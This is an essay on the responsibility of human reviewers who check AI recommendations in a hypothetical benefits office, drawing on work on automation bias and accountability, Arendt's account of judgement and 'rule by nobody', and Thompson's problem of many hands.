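# Human Reviewers of AI Outputs: Responsibility, Interchangeable Roles and Accountable Judgement

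## What reviewers of AI outputs do and what it means to answer for a decision

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output and can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Public bodies and companies use it where a wrong output could hurt someone, such as in decisions on benefits and credit, in hiring and in reading medical scans. The reviewer is there to catch the system's errors. Johann Laux, who studies human review at the University of Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that it is sometimes the last line of defence.

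When there are many cases to review, software can assign them to reviewers who spend a minute or two on each and could be replaced by any colleague with the same training. People disagree about whether anyone in such an office still answers for its decisions. They disagree partly about facts, such as how carefully reviewers look, and partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings.

### A day in the queue

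Imagine a benefits office where an AI system reads each claimant's file and recommends paying, cutting or stopping the benefit. Twenty reviewers check the recommendations. Each gets 300 a day, with 90 seconds per recommendation, which adds up to 7.5 hours.

Once the system has produced its recommendation, the case enters a queue and software passes it to the next free reviewer. Her screen varies by office. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists what a well-run review job could contain. Under that checklist, her screen would show a confidence score (an estimate of how likely the system's output is to be correct) and a plain-language summary of the reasoning, and would hide sensitive data she does not need. She looks for signs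 of trouble, such as payslips that contradict the claimant's declared income. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In the benefits office, the last two steps mean approving, changing or rejecting the recommendation, or passing the case to a senior colleague. She enters a reason, the software logs the decision, and the payment goes out or stops. Weeks later, an auditor may pull the entry from the log; the EDPS gives 10% as an example of the share to sample.

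The checklist also covers reviewers' working conditions, including a cap on cases per shift, no other duties during review, a second independent reviewer for decisions with serious effects, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS offers the checklist as a self-assessment aid, so it is evidence of what regulators think good review needs but not of what offices do.

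Reviewers can often approve an output with a single click but may have to justify an override in writing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a reviewer who must file a report after each override, and who doubts that she could explain herself well, may leave the output as it stands. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) raises a related worry, that reviewers hold back for fear of what follows if the system later turns out to have been right. Both are plausible guesses, but neither document measures the effect.

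If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, each reviewer sees 6 wrong recommendations a day, about one every 75 minutes, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 294. A reviewer who catches 60% of them stops 3.6 on average and lets 2.4 through. If all 20 reviewers catch the same share, the office issues 48 wrong decisions a day out of 6,000. The quota also leaves no spare time for puzzling files, since five minutes on one uses up the time for more than two others.

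The figures are invented and simplified. Real reviewers also overturn correct recommendations, and real errors tend to cluster in unusual files. Still, the figures illustrate why a manager who looks only at daily accuracy would have trouble telling a careful reviewer from one who approves everything unread. The careful reviewer, who catches 60% of the errors and overturns no correct recommendations, is right 99.2% of the time, compared with 98% for the other.

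### Approving, watching and setting goals

Regulators and researchers often use the wider term "human oversight" for any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can step in. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

In the arrangement usually called "human in the loop", nothing takes effect until someone approves it, so if a reviewer in the benefits office leaves her desk, her cases wait. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, and decisions continue even when nobody is watching. Laux expects this second arrangement to matter more as AI agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal, begin to act on their own recommendations. In a third form, sometimes called "human in command", people decide what the system is for, set its thresholds and study the monthly totals, but may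 never open an individual claim.

An analyst with the totals can see that the system stops benefits twice as often for one group of claimants as for another, but a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for separate layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and compliance oversight that enforces legal and contractual duties. The 20 reviewers provide real-time oversight, and it would be a mistake to expect them to do the work of the other two layers.

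*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop". It traces the image of the loop to remotely controlled machines, where information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the moving parts. A benefits decision has no such return path. The paper also objects that the phrase describes equally well a reviewer who reads the file and one who clicks through it, so it can reassure the public without informing it. It recommends asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. This is a fair demand, since the label alone can't establish whether a reviewer is useful, but it doesn't show that reviewers are useless.

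### Four ways of being responsible

Suppose the system wrongly recommends stopping a man's disability benefit, the reviewer approves, and he falls behind on his rent. Is she responsible? *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinctions between causing an outcome, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Legal liability follows its own rules, which vary by country. The reviewer's own responsibility involves four questions that need to be kept separate: whether she caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, owes anyone an account of it, and deserves blame.

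Causation is the easiest to establish. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. Here the set contains the bad recommendation, the office rule that an approval makes a recommendation final, and the reviewer's click. Without the click the man would have kept his benefit that day, so the reviewer is a cause. The people who built the system and the managers who installed it are also causes by this test.

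Porter and colleagues hold that an organisation should clearly state the duty that comes with a job, fit it to the context, make it achievable with the support available, and keep it from clashing with the person's other duties. A duty to catch every error at 90 seconds a case does badly on the last two criteria. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three ways that assigning duties can go wrong: an organisation assigns a duty to nobody, assigns it twice, or fails to tell the person who has it. Gaube and colleagues found a double assignment when they worked through a hiring system with two official overseers, and saw a risk that responsibility would be spread thinly between them.

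Owing an account means owing other people an explanation. A minister may have to explain to parliament a decision she never saw, and she may deserve no blame for it. The reviewer may have caused harm without anyone asking her to explain it.

Blame has the most demanding conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have acted freely (the control condition) and been aware of what she was doing (the knowledge condition). The knowledge condition may require awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it, though philosophers dispute the last of these. Porter and colleagues add that a person who meets both conditions deserves blame only if she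 also fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could expect.

The reviewer knew she was approving a recommendation to stop a benefit, but she did not know the recommendation was wrong. Whether this excuses her depends on why she did not know. If the payslip that would have exposed the error was missing from her screen, most people would excuse her. If it was one click away and she skipped it to save time, her ignorance looks like her own fault, and most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance is not a full excuse.

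That answer leads to a dispute that matters for anyone reviewing their 280th case of the day. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she knowingly did wrong at some earlier moment in letting it arise. A reviewer who skipped the payslip out of habit, without thinking that it mattered, might then escape blame altogether. Opponents find this far too lenient. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed her mind, and they think it is enough that she had the knowledge and could have drawn on it. Their view fits ordinary practice better, but it leaves open how much attention anyone can fairly demand at the end of a long shift.

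Sterz and colleagues connect these conditions with the purpose of review. They hold that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power over it, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive) and the intention to do the job properly. On their account, moral responsibility requires exactly the first three. This result follows from how they define the terms rather than from an experiment. It implies that an office that gives its reviewers too little time or information weakens both the safeguard and the grounds for blaming those reviewers.

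Reviewers may get the blame anyway. In announcing a workshop on the subject, the EDPS observed that the operators at the end of the process often get the blame, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone. The opposite case, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, is called a responsibility gap.

### Being held to account, and having reasons of one's own

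Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. The definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He calls the one who explains the actor and the one who asks the forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. Consequences need not follow, but they must be possible, since for Bovens that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. Publishing the office's error rates would therefore not be enough for accountability until a particular body could question the office about them.

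Philosophers sometimes use "accountability" in another sense. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame rather than having to face a forum. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official. A conscientious reviewer can have this virtue even if no forum ever questions her.

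In Bovens's scheme the actor may be a person or an organisation, so an office can be fully accountable for a decision even if the reviewer plays no part in the process. For example, when the man who lost his benefit appeals, the office sends a lawyer with the log, the policy and the system's stated reasons. The tribunal questions her and orders repayment.

Answerability is narrower and more personal. It means being able to give one's own reasons for a decision and being properly asked for them. Some writers, as in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, use the term for the first stage of accountability, the giving of reasons. The definition here also requires that the reasons be the person's own. Had the tribunal called the reviewer, she might have said that the payslips looked consistent to her, and the tribunal could have pressed her on it. Or she might have been able to say only that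 the system recommended the decision and every box on the list was ticked. In that case she could have reported the office's reasons, but she would have had none of her own.

Automation bias makes the second case more likely. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell markedly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Carelessness is part of the explanation, but Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to focus on other things. When a system is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer has good reason to relax, even though the man with the disability benefit is one of the two cases it gets wrong.

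### What makes a reviewer interchangeable

A reviewer is interchangeable when any other trained person could replace her without changing how the office makes or records the decision. Many people who can be replaced are not interchangeable in this sense. Hospital doctors, for example, cover one another's shifts, but each signs her own diagnosis, may depart from the protocol, and often sees the patient again.

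Four features of the benefits office take these things away:

- Software assigns cases at random, so no reviewer has a claimant who is hers before the file appears.
- A fixed checklist settles what to look at and what counts as a ground for override.
- The log names the post, say "reviewer 14", and leaves out the person who sat there that day.
- The reviewer never hears of the case again, even if the claimant wins an appeal.

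Random assignment makes it harder for reviewers to do favours, a checklist helps them treat like cases alike, and a log that records posts instead of names protects junior staff from being singled out for blame. An appeal also benefits from a reviewer who is new to the case. But these practices weaken different parts of responsibility. The checklist weakens answerability because it supplies the reasons in advance. The log weakens accountability because a forum that wants to question a reviewer must first find out who she was. And a reviewer who never learns how her cases ended has little chance to discover what she keeps missing, which reduces the knowledge that both good checking and fair blame require.

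None of this proves that the 20 reviewers answer for less than they would if each kept her own cases. Their office might be easier to hold to account because its procedure is uniform and its log is complete. The first question is therefore whether interchangeable review weakens individual accountability or only moves it to the office. The second is what the usual remedies change, namely moving reviewers between tasks, training them and auditing their decisions. The third is what political thought can add, particularly Hannah Arendt's account of action and judgement, since governments were filling offices with replaceable people long before they had AI systems to check.

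## Hannah Arendt on action and judgement, applied to AI review

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political theorist who fled the Nazis in 1933 and later settled in the United States. Her work predates AI review, but she wrote a good deal about offices staffed by replaceable people. She thought an office where citizens can find nobody to answer for a decision is a form of tyranny. She also thought that anyone who serves in such an office has to answer for serving. It isn't obvious how both claims could be true of the 20 reviewers in the benefits office.

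### Labour, work and action

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt divided human activity into labour, work and action. Labour, such as growing food, cooking and cleaning, keeps people alive and has to be repeated daily because its products are used up almost at once. Work produces things that last, such as a table, a building or a law, and ends when the thing is finished. Action is speaking or doing something among other people, and through it a person begins something and shows who they are.

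Labour, work and action are aspects of what people do, and one person may move between them in an afternoon. Charlton's *Arendt among the machines* (2025) gives the example of painting a wall, which may count as labour if someone does it for money, but as work if the painter leaves a mural that becomes part of a shared place.

Arendt thought action depends on two facts about human beings. The first, which she called plurality, is that people are equal enough to understand each other and different enough to need speech to do it. The second, natality, is that each birth brings someone new into the world, who can start things that nobody predicted. Arendt thought natality mattered just as much as mortality, which philosophers had long dwelt on.

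Arendt distinguished "who" a person is from "what" she is, and thought that other people learn who she is through what she says and does. A reviewer might be 41, careful, trained in benefits law and good with figures. These qualities describe what she is, and another person could share them all. But she might also tell a staff meeting that the system keeps stopping payments to people who missed an appointment because they were in hospital, and that she will approve no more of these decisions until the rule changes. Her job description doesn't account for this. Because she explains her refusal, others can recognise it as hers, and her colleagues can join her, argue with her or tell the story later. Arendt thought that others often see who a person is better than the person does.

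### Rule by nobody

In "Reflections on Violence" (1969), Arendt added bureaucracy to the traditional categories of government, which were rule by one person, a few or many. She called it rule by nobody, a system of offices so intricate that no one can answer for what it does. If tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, she argued, then rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one who could be asked to account for it.

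The offices Arendt described have people in them, and some of those people give orders. But when the man who lost his disability benefit asks why, he can get three different answers, all of which may be true. The reviewer can say that she followed the checklist, the manager can point to the system's recommendation, and the company that supplied the system can say that the office chose the settings.

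*Obeying Nobody* (2026) connects this with the sociologist Max Weber, who saw impersonality as one of bureaucracy's virtues. It argues that procedure was displacing judgement in offices well before AI, and that algorithmic government takes this further. If so, the reviewers' problem partly predates AI, and the software can't be blamed for all of it.

### Judging without a rule

In Arendt's sense, a person needs judgement when no rule settles the case. She took the idea from Immanuel Kant's theory of beauty. People who call a flower beautiful can't derive the verdict from a rule, but they are claiming more than that they like it, since they expect that others could come to agree. Arendt applied this to politics in her 1970 lectures on Kant. A person judges well by imagining how the case looks from other people's positions, which Arendt, following Kant, called an "enlarged mentality". The person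 still reaches their own verdict rather than taking a poll or adopting someone else's feelings.

In the benefits office, a rule might say that a claimant keeps his payment if he had "good cause" for missing an appointment. Suppose a man missed his appointment because his sister was in labour. The reviewer considers how the case looks to him, to another claimant who struggled in on crutches that morning, and to the taxpayers who fund the scheme. Then she decides whether he had good cause.

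The lectures also link judgement with answerability. Arendt pointed out that Athenian citizens demanded accounts from those who held office, and Socrates extended the demand to opinions. She explained that people giving an account of an opinion must be able to say how they came to hold it and for what reasons, but don't have to prove it. Arendt saw calculation as the opposite of judgement. In "Lying in Politics", her 1971 essay on the Pentagon Papers, she wrote that the officials who planned the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated".

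The philosopher Lisa Herzog notes in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) that some scholars see Arendt's late work as shifting the task of judging from people who act to spectators, who have the distance to consider many points of view. Herzog thinks actors and spectators differ in degree, since a person who acts all day can think about it at night. A reviewer of AI outputs watches what a system proposes, as a spectator does, but she also acts, because her click makes the proposal final. At 90 seconds a case, she has little of the spectator's distance.

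### People deciding together and algorithms deciding

In what Herzog calls "Arendtian practices", people meet as equals, exchange opinions and reach a shared judgement, and sometimes start something new. Arendt looked for these practices mainly in politics, while Herzog finds them in patients' groups, among parents at a school and between colleagues at work. Herzog uses each of Arendt's three ideas to contrast them with decisions by algorithms.

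A hiring system compares data about an applicant with data about existing employees. On plurality, Herzog argues that more data makes the categories finer, but the system still treats the applicant as a member of categories, a "what". As for natality, a system trained on past decisions assumes that old patterns will hold. If graduates of one university did well in the past, it will keep favouring them. When people judge together, each can try to persuade the others. Herzog thinks it makes no sense to try to persuade an algorithm, even less than to try to persuade a rule-bound official, and that the most an applicant can do is guess which inputs will produce the result they want.

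Parts of Herzog's argument have dated. She also relied on AI systems working only within one domain, and general-purpose language models now handle many. A claimant can argue with a chatbot and sometimes change its output. But the core of her contrast holds up better than her examples, because a chatbot bears no consequences when it changes its output and has no standing as the claimant's equal.

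Putting a person back into the decision does not necessarily restore what the algorithm lacks. Herzog leaves room for useful collaboration between people and algorithms, but her Arendtian practices require several people who meet, and the 20 reviewers don't. Each is assigned a file by software and none sees what the others make of it, so the office has very little plurality despite its size. Herzog gives the imagined example of a team of officials whose daily meeting, where they share out tasks and discuss cases, is replaced by an allocation system. They lose a place to ask whether the goals themselves need changing. She offers no count of how often this happens, but her example identifies a loss that would not appear in the office's accuracy figures.

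She draws on this contrast to propose using algorithms for questions where the goal is settled and success is easy to recognise. Where people dispute the goal, or a case doesn't fit the existing categories, she would often prefer a diverse group discussing it face to face to a single official with their own biases. She accepts that other considerations, such as speed in an emergency, can outweigh her reasons for either approach.

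### What kind of activity is queue review?

Most of the reviewer's day looks like labour in Arendt's sense. She clears 300 interchangeable files and finds another 300 the next morning. Charlton reaches a similar conclusion about two kinds of online platform work. The freelancing platform Upwork promises independent craftsmanship, but it also allocates tasks, manages ratings and payments, monitors workers through screenshots and settles their disputes with clients. Charlton studied its workers' discussions on Reddit between 2012 and 2020 and found that they shared an identity as members of the platform more than as practitioners of a craft. They also put in extra effort, some of it unpaid, to do well under the algorithm that allocated the work. His other case is the tagging of images to train AI systems. When he visited a site in Nairobi in 2019, the physical conditions were no worse than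 at other platform workplaces he had seen, but the tasks were repetitive and served no end the workers could recognise.

Both comparisons have limits. People who post on a forum about their troubles may not be typical, and neither a freelancer nor an image tagger has the legal power to stop someone's income. The reviewer's approval is an official decision that can shape a man's life for years and stay on record after she has left, so her job is partly work in Arendt's sense. Charlton counts laws and algorithms among the lasting things that work produces. A reviewer helps to make one when her corrections lead the office to rewrite its rules, but not when nobody looks at them.

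An ordinary override is hardly action in Arendt's sense. If a reviewer rejects a recommendation because the checklist says to reject any based on an expired payslip, she has not begun anything new or revealed anything about herself. The reviewer who announced at the staff meeting that she would approve no more of the hospital cases did act. A reviewer who uses her authority to halt the system and then has to defend this to her colleagues might also be acting. Queue review is therefore mostly labour, with some of the character of work and rare opportunities for action.

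Arendt might have allowed less room for political action at work. On Charlton's reading, she thought that such action could only come from outside the factory, and that a strike was political only insofar as it meant not labouring. Herzog objects that Arendt had assembly lines in mind, and that even car factories had canteens and union meetings. Herzog's looser reading suits an office better, but anyone who relies on it is using Arendt's ideas to reach a conclusion she may not have shared.

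### The cog's excuse

Arendt reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and her book about it caused a furious controversy. She returned to the subject in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that the Montréal Review reprinted in 2023. In it she criticised the "cog" theory, which holds that a functionary is not responsible for the crimes of the government he serves. According to the Harvard Crimson's report on the lecture, she condemned this theory as moral evasion.

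Arendt accepted that explaining how a bureaucracy runs means describing the people in it as cogs, each replaceable without any change to the system. That is nearly the definition of an interchangeable reviewer. But a court judges a person, and if he replies that the system did it and he was only a cog, the court can still ask why "did you become a cog or continue to be a cog?" (quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Ethical Questions*, 2019).

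If the reviewer had refused to approve the recommendation to stop the man's disability benefit, the software would have passed the file to a colleague, who would probably have approved it. So her refusal might not have helped him, but she did approve the recommendation and has to explain why. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Arendt likened the excuse that someone else would have done the same to that of a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody was bound to do it.

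Arendt also rejected the defence of having obeyed orders. She thought that a child obeys, but an adult who carries out an order supports whoever gave it. She wrote in the book that "in politics obedience and support are the same", and said in the lecture that there is "no such thing as obedience in political and moral matters", as quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014).

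The difference between a benefits office and a death camp affects the argument, because Eichmann knew what he was organising. As the Center's *Ethical Questions* describes it, Arendt addressed her question to people who believed a system was evil and chose to work for it anyway. The reviewer can answer that she took the job because she thought careful checking would protect claimants. This is a good answer, but it gets weaker as she learns more. If she knows after a year that the quota makes checking impossible and that the hospital cases keep coming, it is fair to ask why she continued, though her reply deserves some sympathy if she needs the wages. Arendt also accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse from political responsibility, and a reviewer who cannot reject anything without her manager's consent is close to having that excuse.

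The lecture thus reconciles Arendt's two views. Replaceability can hide who rules, but it doesn't excuse the people who served. A claimant who meets only replaceable people never reaches the person who set the quota or bought the system. A forum that overlooked this would question only the reviewer, find her answer poor and stop there, leaving her in a moral crumple zone while the manager who gave her 90 seconds explained nothing.

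### Elden's conditions for responsibility

A court must know who someone was and what she decided before it can ask why she was a cog. Åke Elden argues in two 2026 articles in *AI and Ethics* that responsibility needs discreteness, authorship and publicness, and describes mechanisms that erode them. In the benefits office, discreteness would require a recognisable moment when someone decides, authorship would require that the decision be somebody's, and publicness would require that others can see and question it.

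The office does badly on all of these. One click in a run of 300 hardly stands out as a decision, even to the reviewer who makes it. The system drafts the outcome, the checklist supplies the grounds and the reviewer approves it, so it is hard to say whose decision it is. The log identifies her as "reviewer 14", and the claimant sees only a letter.

Elden's remedies include marked decision events and named authorisation. In an office like this one, the software could stop at certain points and require someone to make a decision separate from the routine approvals. A named person could then authorise the result. Both are changes to procedure, so an office could try them without settling what Arendt meant by action.

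In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Buddeberg distinguishes authorship of an action, a duty of care for a task, and the obligation to justify oneself. She observes that debate about AI has concentrated on authorship and, to some extent, on justification. Even if Elden's authorship condition fails, a reviewer who wrote none of the decision may still owe the claimant care in checking it, and be answerable for that care.

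### The argument in five steps

None of these writers states the case against interchangeable review in quite this form, but one can assemble it from Arendt's ideas:

1. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to give her own reasons for it to people who may question them.
2. She has reasons of her own only if she judged the case.
3. Interchangeable review leaves the reviewer nothing to judge.
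4. So an interchangeable reviewer cannot answer for her decisions.
5. If the reviewers cannot answer for the decisions, nobody can, and the office is an instance of rule by nobody.

The demand for reasons of one's own (1) is part of what answerability means, and Arendt's remarks on Socrates support it. Accountability requires less, since an office can provide it through a lawyer who played no part in the decision. The argument can therefore show at most a loss of answerability. The cog's case complicates this, because it may still be fair to ask people for their reasons when they have no good ones to give, as with someone who answers, "I had no reasons, I just clicked."

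The claim that having one's own reasons requires judgement (2) is too strong as it stands. A reviewer who compares a payslip with the declared income and finds that they match has followed a rule, and she can say in her own words what she saw and why it satisfied her. Yet Kant argued that no rule can tell a person how to apply every rule, because she would need another rule for applying that one. A reviewer still has to see, for example, that a particular letter counts as proof of income. So even work with a checklist requires a little judgement.

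Herzog borrows the legal scholar Danielle Citron's distinction between rules and standards, which helps to repair the premise. A rule sets the outcome in advance for a given set of facts, as when a benefit stops above a certain income. With a standard such as "good cause", the official has to work out what it requires in each case. A reviewer applying a rule may get all the reasons she needs from checking the facts carefully, but one applying a standard has no reasons of her own until she has judged the case.

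Being replaceable does not by itself leave the reviewer with nothing to judge (3). A court may assign cases to its judges by lot, and each of them still judges. Two interchangeable reviewers who follow the same procedure could likewise disagree about the sister in labour. The quota and the checklist restrict judgement more than replaceability does. So would scoring reviewers on how often they agree with each other, because their safest course would then be to guess what the others would do.

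Jun and Lee, in *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil* (2026), defend something close to this premise on a larger scale. They argue that algorithmic government, like totalitarian rule, displaces personal judgement, spreads moral responsibility thinly and reduces people to functional categories. Totalitarian states did this through ideology and terror, while technocracy, on their account, does it through procedure and the authority of those who seem to know best. They state explicitly that they are not claiming the two are morally equivalent. The point about authority fits the benefits office, where a reviewer may suppress a doubt because the system has processed a million files and she has seen one. But theirs is an argument from political theory, which identifies a way judgement could disappear without establishing how often it does.

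Longo, in *Algorithmically mediated judgment* (2025), also starts from Arendt but rejects the usual claim that algorithms eliminate human judgement. He argues that they mediate it by shaping the relation to the world in which people form judgements. His subject is social media, but the idea also applies to AI review. A reviewer who opens a file already marked "stop payment, 94% confidence" reads it differently from one who opens it without a recommendation. She may still judge, so Longo's account describes her position better than the claim that she has nothing to judge. But the claimant may still be at a disadvantage, because the reviewer starts from the recommendation, looks for reasons to depart from it, and must think unprompted of anything the on-screen summary left out.

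With these repairs, intermediate conclusion (4) applies to some reviewers and some cases. A reviewer who decides whether there was "good cause" in 90 seconds, from a summary, probably can't give reasons of her own that would withstand questioning, whereas one who checks payslips against a clear income limit probably can.

The last step (5) does not follow. The manager can give reasons for the quota and the minister for buying the system, and an inquiry can demand them, as a royal commission did over Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. But neither can give a reason concerning this particular man, because neither considered him. The office may thus have nobody who answers for the decision in his case, even though people answer for its policy. This is the failing he will notice, and it is narrower than rule by nobody.

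### Was checking ever action?

Arendt placed administration well below politics, and complained that modern governments had turned politics into a kind of national housekeeping. An official who checked benefit claims by hand in 1960 was not acting in Arendt's sense. This raises an awkward objection for her admirers, since AI review cannot have taken away the official's capacity for action if the job never exercised it. *Obeying Nobody* strengthens the objection by tracing the displacement of judgement to bureaucracy itself.

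The objection succeeds against the claim that interchangeable review destroys action. But the five-step argument doesn't need that claim, because it concerns judgement. On the reading that Herzog takes from the political theorist Seyla Benhabib, judgement belongs to moral life in general, not only to politics. An official in 1960 who decided whether a claimant had good cause was judging, however dull her office, and she could have told him why she turned him down.

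A further reply concerns the conditions for action in Arendt's sense. Drawing on organisation research, Herzog argues that managers could never fully control complex work because watching it closely was difficult and costly. They had to leave staff some freedom to organise themselves, and staff occasionally used it to question what the work was for. Software that assigns each case, times it and records every click makes close control much easier. If Herzog is right, staff in the old office rarely acted in Arendt's sense but had many chances to do so, and managing their work through a software queue reduces those chances. Research could test this claim, which will be truer of some offices than of others.

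Herzog grants that discretion can allow officials private gain, so not all of their old freedom was worth keeping. A claimant who depends on his benefit may care much more about being treated like the previous claimant than about learning who the official is. Arendt gives a reason to value judgement, but she does not show that an office should leave every decision to it.

### Can a signature be empty?

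A sceptic could object to named authorisation as a remedy because people often sign things without reading them. A reviewer whose name appears on each of her 300 daily approvals may check them no better than she did as "reviewer 14". Her name would then give the claimant a false impression that somebody had thought about him. *The Human Condition* partly supports this objection. Arendt wrote there that action without a name attached to it is meaningless, which makes a name necessary for action but does not make it sufficient.

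The best reply is that a signed name, although it cannot make a reviewer exercise judgement, lets a forum find her and ask about the decision, including whether she judged at all. If she signed without judging, a tribunal can expose that. A reviewer who expects to be found may also check more carefully, but that is a prediction to test in field studies of named signatures.

The reply holds only if the person named had the means to decide otherwise. If she had no time to consider a decision, putting her name on it makes her easier to blame but doesn't help anyone learn why it went wrong. This is why marked decision events matter alongside named authorisation. Suppose the office picked out 15 of each reviewer's 300 daily files as ones that call for judgement, and gave her ten minutes for each. Those would take 150 of her 450 minutes, leaving about 63 seconds for each of the other 285 files.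 She could then consider each of the 15 before signing it. But she would have less time to catch unflagged errors in the routine files, unless the office hired more people or lowered the quota.

The office could also ask the people who set the quota, choose the confidence threshold or approve the checklist to sign those decisions. They have usually had days to think and have heard other people's views, so they are more likely than the reviewer to have exercised judgement. The man who lost his benefit could then put his question to someone who chose how much time the reviewer would have for his file.

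## How responsibility is divided among many checkers

The man who wrongly lost his disability benefit could name many people who had a part in it. Developers trained the system, a manager bought it and set the quota, a lawyer drafted the checklist, and a reviewer clicked to approve the decision. To him, this may look like what Arendt called "rule by nobody". Philosophers have tried to work out what each of these people has to answer for, but they disagree about whether such cases have too few responsible people, too many, or the wrong person taking the blame.

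### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he complained that writers on political ethics tended to overlook the problem because they pictured a lone official facing a dilemma.

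Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. One is to hold whoever is at the top responsible, but *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) notes that leaders who "take responsibility" often suffer few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible then stops. The other is to hold only the organisation responsible, which treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. Thompson did not object to fining organisations, but thought individuals should be held responsible as well.

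Thompson held that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These are close to the ordinary conditions for blame, and he thought officials meet them more often than people suppose, because many of the excuses officials give fail.

One such excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson noted that it is more common in organisations than in private life because people in organisations are often "fungible". Arendt had dismissed the excuse as a criminal's appeal to statistics, and Thompson explained why its logic fails. If the reviewer is innocent because a colleague would have approved the file, the colleague would have been innocent too, because a third person would have approved it. Applied to all 20 reviewers, the excuse leaves nobody responsible. Thompson therefore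 adjusted the test for causation by assuming that nobody else was there to approve the file. On that assumption, the man would have kept his benefit without the reviewer's click, so her click was a cause.

How much blame a reviewer deserves for a bad outcome depends on her duties as well as on whether she helped cause it. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, an executive may have contributed less than the workers on the rig but still be one of the most important causes, because he neglected a duty.

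Describing the outcome precisely also helps to identify who is responsible. If the office issues 48 wrong decisions a day, it issues 10,560 in a year of 220 working days, and no individual caused them all. But if the complaint is that the office kept the 90-second limit after staff reported the hospital cases, it points to a manager. She can't escape responsibility by saying she had never heard of this particular man, because on Thompson's account it is enough that she should have known such mistakes were likely. If she says she had no choice, she probably means that she disliked all her options, which may have included setting the hospital cases aside.

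Thompson conceded that this method has a limit. A reviewer who lets 2.4 errors through each day may be doing as well as anyone could at that speed, so the faults of individuals may add up to much less than the harm. He proposed making people responsible for the organisation's design. An investigation separates individual mistakes from structural defects, and the organisation then names overseers who must monitor its structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure. Thompson recognised the irony of adding more hands to solve the problem of many hands. The overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with colleagues.

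Thompson criticised the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared", but he pointed out that a reformer can't learn from this whose job needs to change. The benefits office has the same problem with a log that lists only "reviewer 14". Even a manager who wants to punish nobody may need to know who the reviewer was, what she could see on her screen and how many files she had already cleared.

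### When nobody meets the conditions

Thompson's method works if somebody among the many hands had enough knowledge and control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that there may be no such person when machines learn. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. But if a machine changes its behaviour by learning, they cannot in principle predict what it will do, so Matthias concluded that it is unfair to hold them responsible. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

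Human review puts a person between the machine and the outcome, but it may not close the responsibility gap. The reviewer has formal control because she can reject a bad recommendation. But if nothing on her screen reveals the error, she lacks the knowledge she would need to deserve blame. The developers may lack that knowledge too, in which case the gap remains.

In 2021, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four. In the benefits office they would look like this:

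- A culpability gap, if nobody can fairly be blamed for the man's loss.
- A moral accountability gap, if the people involved can't explain to him or to each other why they acted as they did.
- A public accountability gap, if the office can't explain the decision to a tribunal or to parliament.
- An active responsibility gap, if the people who build and run the system don't know their duties towards claimants, or lack the means or the motivation to fulfil them.

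These gaps need different remedies. A complete log and a well-prepared lawyer may close the public accountability gap while leaving it unclear whom to blame. Training reviewers may narrow the active responsibility gap, but it can't make anyone culpable for past errors.

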